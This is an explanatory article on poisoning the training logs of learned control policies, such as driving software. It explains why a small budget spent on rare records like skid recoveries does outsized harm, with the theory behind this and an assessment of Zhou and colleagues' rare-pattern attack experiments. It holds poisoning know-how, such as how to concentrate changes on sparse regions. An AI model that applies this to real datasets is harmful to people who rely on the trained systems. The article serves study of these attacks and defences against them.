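# Data poisoning aimed at rare behaviours in learned policies

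## Learning from recorded behaviour, and how the record can be tampered with

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning system learns. It can affect any system that learns from examples, including systems that learn to act, such as driving software or the controller of a robot arm. Engineers often train these on recordings of earlier behaviour, most of which is routine. A car spends nearly all its time holding its lane at a steady speed, and its recoveries from skids may fill a few minutes in a log of many weeks. What the trained system does in a skid depends heavily on those minutes, so an adversary could change that behaviour by removing or altering a tiny share of the log.

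### Two ways to learn from a log

The log consists of trajectories, each of which records one run. Each step of a trajectory contains a state (speed, rotation of the car, the road ahead), the driver's action (steering angle, brake pressure), the state that followed and, in many datasets, a reward, a number scoring how well that step went. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a single step a transition, and give the size of the same dataset either in trajectories or in transitions, which are much more numerous. Training turns the log into a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

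Behaviour cloning, the simpler method, learns to predict the action the driver took in each recorded state. It ignores rewards and copies a clumsy driver as readily as a good one, so it suits logs from experts. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to estimate how much reward each action leads to over the rest of the run, then favours the actions with high estimates. In principle, the resulting policy can drive better than the people in the log. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, place the two methods at opposite ends of a range of datasets. Cloning works on purely expert data, while most standard offline algorithms need data that cover every state and action, including actions no competent driver would choose. Most real datasets fall in between.

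Neither method lets the policy act during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries actions and observes the results, but *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that in driving or medical diagnosis this means experimenting with possibly bad policies while human lives are at stake. Learning from a fixed log avoids such experiments, but it also means the learner can't check a doubtful record by trying the action.

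*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a fixed dataset can mislead a learner. There are two actions, one worth 1 on average and the other worth 0, and each recorded reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset holds many records of the good action and exactly one of the bad action. The recorded average of the good action falls below 1 half the time, and the single record of the bad action is 1 or more with a probability of at least 0.15. A learner that picks the action with the higher average therefore picks the bad one at least 7.5 per cent of the time, however many records of the good action are added. A learner that could act in the world would try the bad action a few more times and correct its estimate. A behaviour cloner cannot run such tests either. If the log shows a driver braking hard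 in a skid, the cloner cannot find out what braking hard does.

A learner that cannot try things out usually relies on pessimism instead. It subtracts a penalty from its estimate for each action, and the penalty grows as the records of that action get fewer. In the simplest algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so a fall from 100 records to 50 raises it by about 41 per cent. This guards against the lucky draw in the example above, and it usually does little harm. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when the log comes from something close to the best policy, the rarely recorded actions are mostly ones that the best policy would not take anyway. Deleting records can make that assumption false. Once enough recoveries are gone, the right action in a skid is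 also rarely recorded, and a pessimistic learner lowers its estimate for that action too.

### Coverage, occupancy and the concentrability coefficient

How thin is too thin depends on how often the policy will need the records. Occupancy measures that need. It is, roughly, a normalised count of how often a given policy visits each state-action pair when it runs, as Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, put it. For tasks without a fixed end, the standard definition gives later steps less weight:

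$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^{2}\,p_2(s,a) + \cdots\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s a state, a an action, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1; p₀(s,a) is the probability that the policy starts in state s and takes action a there, p₁(s,a) the same probability one step later, and so on. The factor in front makes all the occupancies add up to 1. Coverage is then a matter of how well the data represent the states, actions and sequences that the target policy needs, the target policy being the one that training ought to find. The concentrability coefficient condenses coverage into one number, the worst ratio between need and supply:

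$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where μ(s,a) is the share of the data that the pair makes up. As long as every pair counts, C cannot be less than 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1 and a surplus on one pair means a shortfall on another. A value near 1 indicates data close to what the target policy itself would have produced.

Suppose a toy log has 2,000 records and two states, one in which the tyres grip and one in which the car skids. The target policy holds its lane while the tyres grip and countersteers in a skid.

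| State and action | Share of target policy's visits | Records | Share of data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip, hold lane | 0.98 | 1,940 | 0.970 | 1.01 |
| Grip, brake hard | 0 | 30 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Skid, countersteer | 0.02 | 10 | 0.005 | 4 |
| Skid, brake hard | 0 | 20 | 0.010 | 0 |

The coefficient C is 4, a value that depends on just ten records. Deleting five of them raises it to just under 8. In the worst-case theory set out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the number of records a learner needs for a near-best policy grows in proportion to C (up to logarithmic factors), so losing five of 2,000 records roughly doubles the data requirement. This doubling applies to the theoretical guarantee and does not predict how many more cars will crash.

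Now delete all ten. The ratio for countersteering becomes 0.02 divided by 0, and the literature has two conventions for this case.

Chen and colleagues set the ratio to 0 only when it is 0/0, which covers pairs that neither the policy nor the data visit. Under this convention, C is infinite if the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that consistent improvement of the policy is then impossible from the data alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with the result that no algorithm can guarantee doing better than whoever collected the data in this case.

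The other convention leaves out any pair that doesn't occur in the data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) takes the maximum only over the remaining pairs, to keep the coefficient finite, and Hong and Tewari likewise bound the ratio only where the data share is positive. Under this convention, removing all ten countersteering examples from the toy log drops that row from the calculation, and C falls from 4 to about 1.005, so the log scores better without the examples than with them. C can also fall below 1 when pairs are left out. A low coefficient is therefore not reassuring unless the reader knows which convention was used.

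The toy table calculates its shares by counting records, as in Zhou and colleagues' definition, whereas Chen and colleagues define μ as the distribution that generated the records. An adversary who edits a finished log changes the counts but not that distribution. The table also supplies the target policy's visits, which are unknown in practice because the best policy is what training is supposed to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the exact coefficient as impossible to compute from data and recommends approximations. Zhou and colleagues extend the ratio from single pairs to whole sequences of steps, and their attack relies on this extended version.

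### Kinds of tampering, and who could do it

An adversary can delete records from a dataset, distort existing records by altering their states, actions or rewards, or insert fabricated ones. The budget is the number or share of records that the adversary can change in these ways. Liu and colleagues allow up to a fixed number of deletions, distortions or insertions in any mix. Zhang and colleagues instead let the adversary inspect the whole dataset and then replace a fixed share of the records with anything.

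An adversary's budget can be counted in trajectories or transitions, and the choice makes a large difference. A one-minute run logged ten times a second holds 600 transitions, so a budget of 50 trajectories can mean 30,000 altered transitions. Liu and colleagues choose the unit according to when the tampering happens. If the adversary interferes while the car is driving, one altered action changes everything that follows in that run, so they count trajectories. They count transitions when the adversary edits a finished log, because changing one transition there leaves the others as they were.

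Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker is a malicious data provider or data processor. They say offline reinforcement learning invites open sharing, in which anyone can publish recorded experience and developers train on it to save the cost of collecting their own. A provider can withhold, falsify or invent its own runs but ordinarily cannot alter anyone else's. A processor who cleans, converts or merges the logs handles everyone's records, and can delete some of them in a step that looks like routine filtering. Labelling firms, which Zhou and colleagues do not discuss, would probably fall in between. A firm that scores clips can distort the scores or mark clips as unusable, but would have little excuse for editing steering angles. These points are assumptions about access and do not show that anyone has used it.

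Random corruption is the baseline for judging whether an attack is worse than accidental damage. It changes the same number of records in the same way, but selects them without regard to content. This slightly understates the harm accidents can do, because real accidents don't always affect all kinds of records equally. For example, a camera mount that shakes loose in violent manoeuvres would damage exactly the skid records, even without an adversary.

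Take a driving log of 10,000 trajectories, of which 100 contain a skid recovery, and an adversary who can change 50 trajectories. The budget is 0.5 per cent of the log. Random choice hits 0.5 of the 100 recoveries on average; about 60 per cent of the time it hits none, and it hits three or more in fewer than two draws out of a hundred. Targeted choice hits 50. The local contamination rate, meaning the share of changed records within one region of the data, is then 50 per cent among the recoveries, a hundred times the average under random choice. (Zhang and colleagues prove a worst-case result for an adversary who spends the whole budget on the least-sampled pair.)

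Each kind of change leaves the learner with different data. After targeted deletion, the log holds 50 genuine recoveries among 9,950 trajectories. After distortion, it still holds 100 recoveries, but half are false, so the learner has no majority to follow. If the adversary inserts 50 false recoveries, all 100 genuine ones remain and a third of the total is false. These counts alone don't show how much worse the policy gets. If 50 examples are plenty for learning to countersteer, deleting the other 50 may have almost no effect.

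### Three senses of "rare"

Skid recovery is rare in the data if few records contain it, and anyone with the log and a workable definition of a skid can count them. It is rarely needed if the car seldom skids under the policy's control, which depends partly on how the policy drives, because a cautious policy skids less on the same roads. It is rare in the world if the roads where the car is eventually driven seldom produce the conditions for a skid, whatever the log contains.

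How often a behaviour appears in the record can easily differ from how often the policy will need it. If a firm records only in summer but sells cars in Norway, skids will be rare in its log but not for its customers. If it stages skids on a test track, they will be common in the log but rare for its customers. Zhou and colleagues mention that straight driving can swamp turning in a driving dataset, yet almost every trip requires turning, even though it takes up a small share of time steps. Reversing down a motorway is also rare in the data, but no sensible policy ever does it, and deleting every record of it would do no harm. An adversary who ranks records by scarcity alone will waste part of the budget on such records, and an auditor who does the same will waste time on them.

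The concentrability coefficient compares how often the target policy needs a behaviour with how often the data contains it, and this ratio can look harmless even after an attack. Suppose the target policy needs a skid recovery in one run out of a hundred, and a log of 10,000 trajectories contains recoveries at the same rate. The ratio for this behaviour, counted by trajectories, is then 1. Deleting 50 of the recoveries raises it only to about 2, which is mild by the standards of the theory. The ratio doesn't measure how serious a failure is. With one skid per hundred runs, a policy that fails to recover from half its skids fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, which would hardly change an average score over ordinary driving.

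## Why the same budget does more harm where data are sparse

### From a small budget to a large local share

Suppose an adversary can change a share e of a dataset and spends all of it in a region that holds a share p of the records. As long as e is no larger than p, the local contamination rate there is

$$\text{local rate} = \frac{e}{p}$$

and once e exceeds p, the adversary controls every record in the region. In the driving log of 10,000 trajectories, the 50 changes that reach half of the skid recoveries would make up only 10 per cent of a region with 500 trajectories and 1 per cent of one with 5,000. An adversary who picked trajectories at random would have to change about 5,000 of them to spoil half of the recoveries.

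Many defences against false records work only if more than half of the records are genuine. For example, the median of 100 recorded rewards stays within the range of the genuine ones if 49 are false, but an adversary who falsifies 51 can set it to any value. A budget of 0.5 per cent is far too small to falsify half of the log as a whole.

A high local rate doesn't always do much damage overall, however. Software that labels photographs usually meets new photographs in about the same proportions as in its training data, so a region with 1 per cent of the training data also accounts for about 1 per cent of later use. If tampering spoils half of the predictions in that region, the overall error rate rises by 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. That is just e again, because the small p that raised the local rate also reduces the region's weight in the average. For a policy, the weight depends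 on where its own actions take it. If it spends a share q of its time in the region, the same damage counts for

$$q \times \frac{e}{p} = e \times \frac{q}{p}$$

where q/p is a ratio of need to supply, as in the concentrability coefficient.

In the driving example, q and p are both 1 per cent (counting by trajectories), so this formula alone gives the targeted adversary no advantage. The advantage comes partly from voting. If one record in every two hundred is false and the false records are spread evenly, they are outvoted nearly everywhere and change almost nothing, but sound records can't outvote false ones that make up half of the recoveries. The adversary also gains because a wrong action in a skid usually does far more harm than one on a straight road.

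### A limit on every learner

Zhang and colleagues prove that an adversary who concentrates the budget in this way can defeat any learner. With S states and A actions there are SA state-action pairs, so at least one pair holds no more than 1/(SA) of the records. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that pair reaches a local corruption rate of at least SA × e, and can shift the pair's average recorded reward by about the same amount.

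Suppose a log has 10,000 transitions across 20 states and five actions, and the adversary can change 50 of them. The least-recorded of the 100 state-action pairs has at most 100 records, so the adversary can shift its average reward by 0.5. The proof compares two worlds. In the plain world, one familiar action gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time, and nothing else gives a reward. The rich world is the same, except that the least-recorded pair gives a reward of 1 half of the time. About 50 of that pair's 100 records show a reward, and the adversary sets them all to 0, which makes the log look exactly like an untouched log from the plain world.

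Any learner must make the same choice in both worlds. If it picks the familiar action, it loses 0.25 per step in the rich world, and if it picks the rarely recorded one, it loses 0.25 per step in the plain world. If it tosses a coin to decide, it loses half as much on average, but in both worlds. The construction lets the agent repeat its choice for nearly the whole run, so over 100 steps a loss of 0.25 per step adds up to about 25.

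The numbers of records and rewards vary by chance, and sometimes the adversary runs out of changes before the disguise is complete. Zhang and colleagues show that it succeeds at least a quarter of the time. In the worst case, then, any learner falls short of the best policy by an amount of order

$$d\,H\,e$$

where H is the number of steps in a run and "of order" leaves out a constant factor. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for every pair, d equals SA. The theorem also covers problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on d known features of each pair, and there d can be much smaller than the number of pairs. Once d reaches 1/e, the bound is of the same order as the whole reward available in a run. For a budget of 0.5 per cent, that takes only 200 separate pairs.

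The adversary doesn't need much power for this. Changing rewards is enough, and so is knowing how often each pair gets sampled, without sight of the records themselves. A learner that could choose the proportions of the data in advance would not escape either, because an even spread still leaves each pair with only 1/(SA). (Zhang and colleagues' own algorithms come close to the bound in d and e when the data cover everything.)

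In robust supervised learning, and in the simpler task of estimating a mean from partly false data, statisticians have methods whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the penalty for size in reinforcement learning to a multi-task effect. The learner has to estimate SA separate averages, one for each state-action pair, from one mixed dataset, and the adversary can choose which of them to attack. The photograph example suggests that this matters especially for a policy, because optimising for high rewards will steer it towards the one pair whose average is false.

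A later result points the same way for a different kind of tampering. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, consider an adversary who interferes with what happens after each action during data collection and leaves the rewards alone. They prove a lower bound on the loss of order

$$\frac{C}{T \times \text{Cov}}$$

where C is the total amount of corruption, T the number of trajectories and Cov a measure of how well the data cover the possibilities. C/T plays the part of e and Cov the part of p, though Ye and colleagues measure C by how far the adversary shifts the transition probabilities and do not simply count records. So the division by coverage does not depend on false rewards. Both lower bounds are worst cases. They establish that some problem exists in which the loss is this large, and an ordinary driving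 log may be much more forgiving.

### Fifty records and two actions

A second theorem by Zhang and colleagues needs only one state and two actions. Action 1 pays a reward of 1 a quarter of the time, and action 2 pays 1 half of the time. A log of 10,000 records contains 100 of action 1, of which 25 show a reward. The adversary changes 50 of the other 75 from 0 to 1. This raises the average for action 1 from 0.25 to 0.75, so a learner that compares averages prefers it to action 2 and loses 0.25 in expected reward each time it acts.

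Fifty random changes would alter half a record of action 1 on average, moving its estimate by at most about 0.005. Nobody would notice, because the average of 100 such records varies by about 0.04 by chance. The targeted adversary needs only 26 of its 50 changes to push the estimate for action 1 above 0.5. Someone flipping rewards at random would have to flip about 5,000, half of the log, to make the two averages equal.

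Even a more careful learner can't detect the tampering from the log, because the log would look the same in a clean world, where nobody has altered the data and action 1 really yields a reward three-quarters of the time. Any learner that does well on clean data has to choose action 1 in that world, so it also chooses action 1 in the tampered one. The theorem states this for every learner whose loss shrinks towards zero in all clean worlds as the data grow. A learner warned that 50 records might be false could choose action 2 to be safe, but it would then lose 0.25 per action in the clean world.

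The loss grows as action 1 gets rarer. If the log holds only 50 records of it, the adversary can change all of them and make an action that never earns a reward appear to always earn one. The loss is then 0.5 per action. Zhang and colleagues show that for any budget up to half the data, however small, there is a problem in which the loss is at least this large with probability at least a quarter. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the adversary's share of the records and action 1's share both stay the same.

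Good coverage of the target policy does not help either. In the tampered world the best policy always takes action 2, which makes up 99 per cent of the data, so the concentrability coefficient is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. By that measure the log is almost ideal. The attack still works because the adversary made an action that the best policy never takes look attractive.

An agent free to experiment could fill the sparse region by trying the action more often. If it alternated between the two actions for 10,000 trials, it would collect 5,000 results for each, and the same 50 changes, all spent on action 1, would shift that action's average by only 0.01. With a car, collecting the missing data this way would mean skidding it deliberately.

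Both theorems rely on false rewards, which a behaviour cloner does not use, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the growth with d is avoidable in imitation learning. But a small budget can still corrupt most of the actions recorded in a rare situation. If an adversary replaces countersteering with hard braking in 51 of the 100 recoveries, hard braking becomes the majority response to a skid in the log.

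### Records that nothing else can replace

The 100 recoveries may not be interchangeable, although counting them treats them as if they were. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, developed a theory of irreplaceable records for classification. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For the class "bird", these could be images that differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Many of the rare ones appear only once in the dataset. Feldman assumes that the learner cannot infer the labels of many of these single examples from the rest of the data. In those cases, the one record contains all the information the learner has about the subpopulation.

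Whether the record is worth fitting depends on how often its subpopulation will come up again. If that is about once in n new cases, fitting it lowers the error rate by something of the order of 1/n. If the record is a freak that will practically never recur, fitting it gains nothing. The learner has one example in either case and cannot tell which kind it is. The cost of leaving such examples out is at least

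$$\text{excess error} \ge \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

where the excess is over the best achievable error, and τ₁ is how common a subpopulation is on average, given that it appeared exactly once.

Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 items and n = 50,000 examples, each example that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the error if its item appears only once in the data. That is roughly five times what it would add if every such example came from the rarest item. About 17 per cent of the examples are of this kind, and with ten balanced classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15 per cent.

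The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example comes from a subpopulation with many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them. If there are no others, and the recorded label is still the most likely one given everything else, the learner can do no better than accept it. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) shows that under some long-tailed mixtures, a near-optimal learner has to memorise even examples that it could have ignored with almost no loss. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for images and language, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it.

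Although neither paper is about poisoning, both have clear implications for an adversary. Deleting one record can remove a whole subpopulation from the training data, and falsifying it can teach the learner a wrong rule for that subpopulation, which no other record would contradict. Suppose the 100 recoveries consist of 60 on wet bends, 30 on gravel, nine on snow and one on ice with a trailer attached. If a trailer calls for different steering, the adversary needs a budget of one record. An auditor who just counts the 100 recoveries will miss this weakness. Finer categories would help only up to a point, because Feldman's subpopulations depend on how the learner represents its data and need not match any category a person would name.

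The argument carries over to policies only under two conditions. First, fitting a record must change the predictions for other members of its subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. He expects this of methods that copy the nearest recorded example, proves it for linear classifiers when the subpopulations are distinct enough, and thinks it likely for deep networks. In later experiments on image datasets, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found many pairs of training and test images linked in this way. Second, the rest of the data must not already teach what the record teaches. If ordinary steering corrections already teach a car how to handle a trailer on ice, the policy doesn't need the single record, and an attacker would gain little by corrupting it.

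### Errors that lead into emptier regions

Unlike a classifier's label, a policy's action affects the next input, so one wrong action can lead to states that the log barely covers. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how, in behaviour cloning, a small error may take the policy to a state outside the demonstrations, where it makes a larger error and moves on to further unfamiliar states.

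Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let η be the probability that the cloner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each of the H steps in a run cost between 0 and 1. If J stands for the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{cloner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + H^{2}\eta$$

The bound contains H² because the cloner may never recover from an error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The cloner makes its first error at step t with probability η(1−η)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summing probability times loss over all t gives an expected total loss no greater than either H²η or H.

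In a one-minute run of 600 steps, a cloner that errs once in 10,000 steps would lose an expected 0.06 steps if each error spoiled only one step. If the first error ruined every step after it, the expected loss would be about 18 steps, and the bound allows for 36. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples in which the extra loss does grow with the square of the run's length.

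The error rate η is a poor guide to tampering with rare behaviours, because it averages over the states the expert visits and an expert seldom skids. If each of the log's 100 recoveries takes three seconds, or 30 steps, together they make up 3,000 of its 6 million steps. A cloner that gets only those steps wrong agrees with the expert 99.95 per cent of the time, but crashes in every skid.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is also far too high in this case. With η at 0.0005 it allows an extra cost of 180 steps per run, but the errors all fall in one run out of a hundred, so the true figure can't exceed six. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse errors by whole runs and show that the cost of cloning can grow in proportion to H instead of H². Their result requires a deterministic expert, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the same parameters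 at every time step, and training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the recorded action a low probability. The growth is quadratic again if each step has separate parameters or, in general, if the expert acts partly at random. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that even in Ross and Bagnell's worst case, a single recorded run is enough to learn perfect behaviour. The H² therefore describes how an error rate turns into cost, but doesn't by itself determine how much data a cloner needs.

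The more favourable result holds for an untouched log because, under the logarithmic loss, a deterministic candidate that contradicts even one recorded action receives an infinite penalty. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than a small share of runs will almost certainly have contradicted at least one action, so training rules it out. A candidate that brakes hard in every skid contradicts 100 runs in the full driving log. After 50 deletions it still contradicts 50, so training still rules it out. After 100 deletions it contradicts none, so training can select it, and it can then fail in 1 per cent of runs however many routine runs the log contains. If the adversary falsifies 50 recoveries instead, the false records also rule out the candidate that steers correctly.

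The cost of an error also depends on whether anyone can recover from it. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Their bound on the extra cost is then

$$u\,H\,\eta$$

provided that η is the error rate over the states that the learner itself visits. If an expert needs two seconds to put things right, u is about 20 steps. The cloner that errs once in 10,000 steps then loses at most 1.2 steps per run. But a fixed log of expert driving can't supply that error rate. Ross and colleagues obtain it with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the learned policy and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Without such an arrangement, the recoveries that happen to be in the log are the only demonstrations of how to get out of trouble. An adversary who removes them leaves u as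 it was, since an expert could still recover, but leaves the cloner with no example to copy.

### When sparse data are not a weakness

Sparsity by itself harms nobody. In their proof, Ross and colleagues write the extra cost of a policy as a sum over the states it visits, and each term is what the policy loses by taking its own action there instead of the expert's. Restricting that sum to one region gives a rough estimate of what tampering there can do:

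$$\text{harm} \approx \text{need} \times \text{dependence} \times \text{cost}$$

The harm from poisoning a region depends on how often the policy enters it, how much the changed records raise the chance of a wrong action there, and how much worse that action makes the run turn out. If any of these factors is close to zero, the region is a poor target, however few records it holds.

The table applies this to the driving example, treating each skid as a single decision and counting only crashes that follow a skid. The values for dependence and cost are assumptions chosen to show how the factors combine. The cloner copies recorded actions in proportion to how often they occur.

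| Change to the log | Need (skids per run) | Dependence | Cost (crashes per wrong action) | Extra crashes per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False actions in 50 random trajectories | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 | 5 |
| False actions in 50 recoveries | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 500 |
| 50 recoveries deleted, the other 50 suffice | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| All 100 deleted, routine driving suggests braking | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | 900 |
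| All 100 deleted, small slides teach countersteering | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| False actions in 50 recoveries, skids very rare in use | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| False actions in 50 recoveries, skids only at walking pace | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 10 |

Falsifying actions in targeted records does a hundred times as much harm as falsifying them in randomly chosen records. This matches the ratio of the two local contamination rates because this cloner's errors rise in proportion to the share of false records. By contrast, a policy that always takes the most common recorded action would be unaffected by 49 false recoveries but would fail in every skid after 51.

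The number of records measures dependence worst of all the factors, because a learner can also draw on records of similar situations. A log of ordinary driving contains thousands of small slides on wet corners, and a learner that treats a skid as a larger slide may countersteer without a full skid to copy. This corresponds to a small d in Zhang and colleagues' bound. When a few features describe every pair, records of one pair also inform the estimates for others, and the adversary has fewer separate averages to choose from. Generalisation can also produce the wrong action. Braking is a sensible response to most surprises on a dry road, and a learner with no skids in its data may well extend that habit to ice. Deleting records therefore does the most harm when a rare situation requires the opposite of the usual action.

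The need for a behaviour also depends on the policy, so it should not be estimated from the expert's driving alone. A car that has learned to brake on ice will spin, and may skid again before it has recovered, so it may need to correct skids more often than the expert did. In the two-action example, the best policy never takes action 1, so an auditor who looked only at that policy would put the need at zero and predict no harm. After the tampering, the learned policy takes action 1 every time. Need and dependence are then both 1, the cost is 0.25, and their product is the learner's actual loss, 0.25 per action.

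## What the attack experiments did and found

If harm is roughly need times dependence times cost, an attacker who picks the right few records should do far more damage than one who picks at random. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this idea on simulated robots and a simulated car. They altered the rarest behaviours in each log to resemble common ones. Policies trained on the altered logs lost most of their return, the total reward earned over a run.

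### The rare-pattern attack

Three of the four tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward a robot for moving forward quickly. Walker2D has two legs, Hopper has one, and Half-Cheetah runs on a front leg and a back leg. The fourth task uses the driving simulator CARLA, where the policy has to keep a car moving smoothly along its lane. The logs come from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded runs. Each MuJoCo log holds a million steps, and the CARLA log holds 100,000.

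Zhou and colleagues trained four learners on each log: behaviour cloning and three offline reinforcement learning methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL), BEAR and BCQ. The three offline reinforcement learning methods discourage the policy, in different ways, from straying far from the recorded actions.

To find rare behaviours, the attacker first sorted all steps into a few groups of similar steps (eight on Walker2D). The attacker then took short sequences, usually of five steps, and noted which groups each one passed through, ignoring repeats. A robot that stays in group 3 for four steps and then enters group 7 has the pattern 3–7. The attacker picked the rarest patterns and slightly shifted the states and actions in those sequences so that the same grouping would assign them a frequent pattern. In a second version, the attacker first trained a policy on the clean log and grouped the steps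 by the features the policy's network had learned.

In the main experiments, the attacker could alter 1 per cent of the log and shift each reading by less than 5 per cent of the largest reading in the same step. A Walker2D state has 17 readings of position, angle and speed. If the largest is 4, the attacker can shift any of them by almost 0.2, enough to nearly triple a reading of 0.1.

The policies lost an average of 83 per cent of their return when the attack grouped steps by their raw readings, and 90 per cent when it grouped them by learned features. The table gives returns for two of the learners before and after the version that used raw readings.

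| Task | CQL, clean log | CQL, altered log | Cloning, clean log | Cloning, altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,132 | 438 | 744 | 107 |
| Hopper | 3,158 | 380 | 3,450 | 384 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,822 | 626 | 4,017 | 516 |
| CARLA | 191 | 61 | 384 | 128 |

All 16 combinations of task and learner lost at least 67 per cent. Increasing the budget from 1 to 5 per cent of the log raised the average losses only slightly, to 89 and 93 per cent.

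A much smaller budget also seems to have been enough. On Walker2D, Zhou and colleagues tried an attacker who could reach only 1 per cent of the log, and CQL still lost 70 per cent of its return. They also report results for this attacker at a budget of 5 per cent, which makes sense only if the budget is a share of the steps within reach. On that reading, the 70 per cent loss came from altering about 100 steps in a log of a million. Altering 50,000 steps raised the loss only to 90 per cent. It would be surprising for a network to lose most of its ability after training on 999,900 untouched steps, and missing examples alone would not explain it.

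### Rare patterns against other targets

Zhou and colleagues applied small shifts to sequences chosen in four ways: at random, by each of two value-based rules from earlier attacks on trained policies, and by rarity. Choosing by rarity did the most damage. They suggest that high-value sequences are mostly common ones, such as driving fast in a straight line, which the learner has seen so often that a few altered examples have little effect. They show the comparison only as a chart and don't state the size of the gap between rare and random targets, which is the most important number in the case for targeting rare sequences.

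Another chart shows that altering the rare sequences to look common did more harm than deleting them or shifting them without aiming for a common pattern. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that alteration removes a rare pattern and also distorts the common patterns it joins. Deletion is the cleaner test of coverage because it removes examples without adding false ones. If alteration does more harm, some of that harm presumably comes from what the policy learns from the altered records, which coverage alone does not explain.

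It is also unclear how much behaviour the alteration removes. Suppose the grouping separates slow from fast driving at 50 km/h. Changing a recorded speed from 51 to 49 moves the record to a different group and lowers the count of its old pattern by one. But the learner doesn't use these groups, so it still trains on a car doing almost exactly what it did before, at a slightly lower speed. The attack may therefore remove a pattern from the attacker's count while leaving the behaviour nearly intact in the log, unless the shift affects a small but important reading.

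Some smaller comparisons are meant to show that sequences matter more than single steps. Shifting five consecutive steps reduced CQL's return on Walker2D by 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for shifting scattered steps. A version of CQL that adds up rewards over five steps before each estimate lost 91 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the ordinary version. These differences are too small to be strong evidence. Sorting the steps into six groups instead of eight made a larger difference, reducing the loss from 86 to 78 per cent.

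Zhou and colleagues also report only one random seed per task, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. They averaged each return over 50 test runs, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training. With one seed, nobody can tell whether a difference of two points would appear again if training were repeated with another seed.

Unlucky seeds probably don't explain the main result, though, because they would have had to affect all 16 combinations. Either the altered logs do this much damage, or the experiment had a systematic error, for example in how it rebuilt the logs after the changes. Another group could find out which by running the attack from scratch.

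### The bound for sequences

Zhou and colleagues base the attack on a version of the concentrability coefficient for sequences:

$$C_{\tau} = \max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

Here τ is a sequence of l steps, d^π(τ) the probability that the target policy produces it, and μ(τ) its probability in the data. They argue that this coefficient can be as large as the single-step coefficient C raised to the power l. They then consider the error in the learner's value estimates, summed over the sequence with later steps discounted, and conclude that it is at most

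$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,C^{l}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward and ε the error the learner makes on the data themselves.

In the toy log of 2,000 records, C was 4, so for five steps the factor C^l is 1,024. Deleting five of the ten countersteering records raises it to more than 32,000. Zhou and colleagues list it as a contribution that poor coverage amplifies learning errors exponentially, but their formula is a ceiling, and the errors may lie far below it. (The lower bounds discussed earlier are stronger in this respect, since they guarantee a loss in at least one problem.)

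The bound may also be too high to exclude anything. No single value estimate can be wrong by more than 2R_max/(1−γ), so the errors over five steps can't total more than five times that amount. With ε at 0.01, the bound for the toy log is about ten times 2R_max/(1−γ) before any records are deleted, which is already more than the largest possible total.

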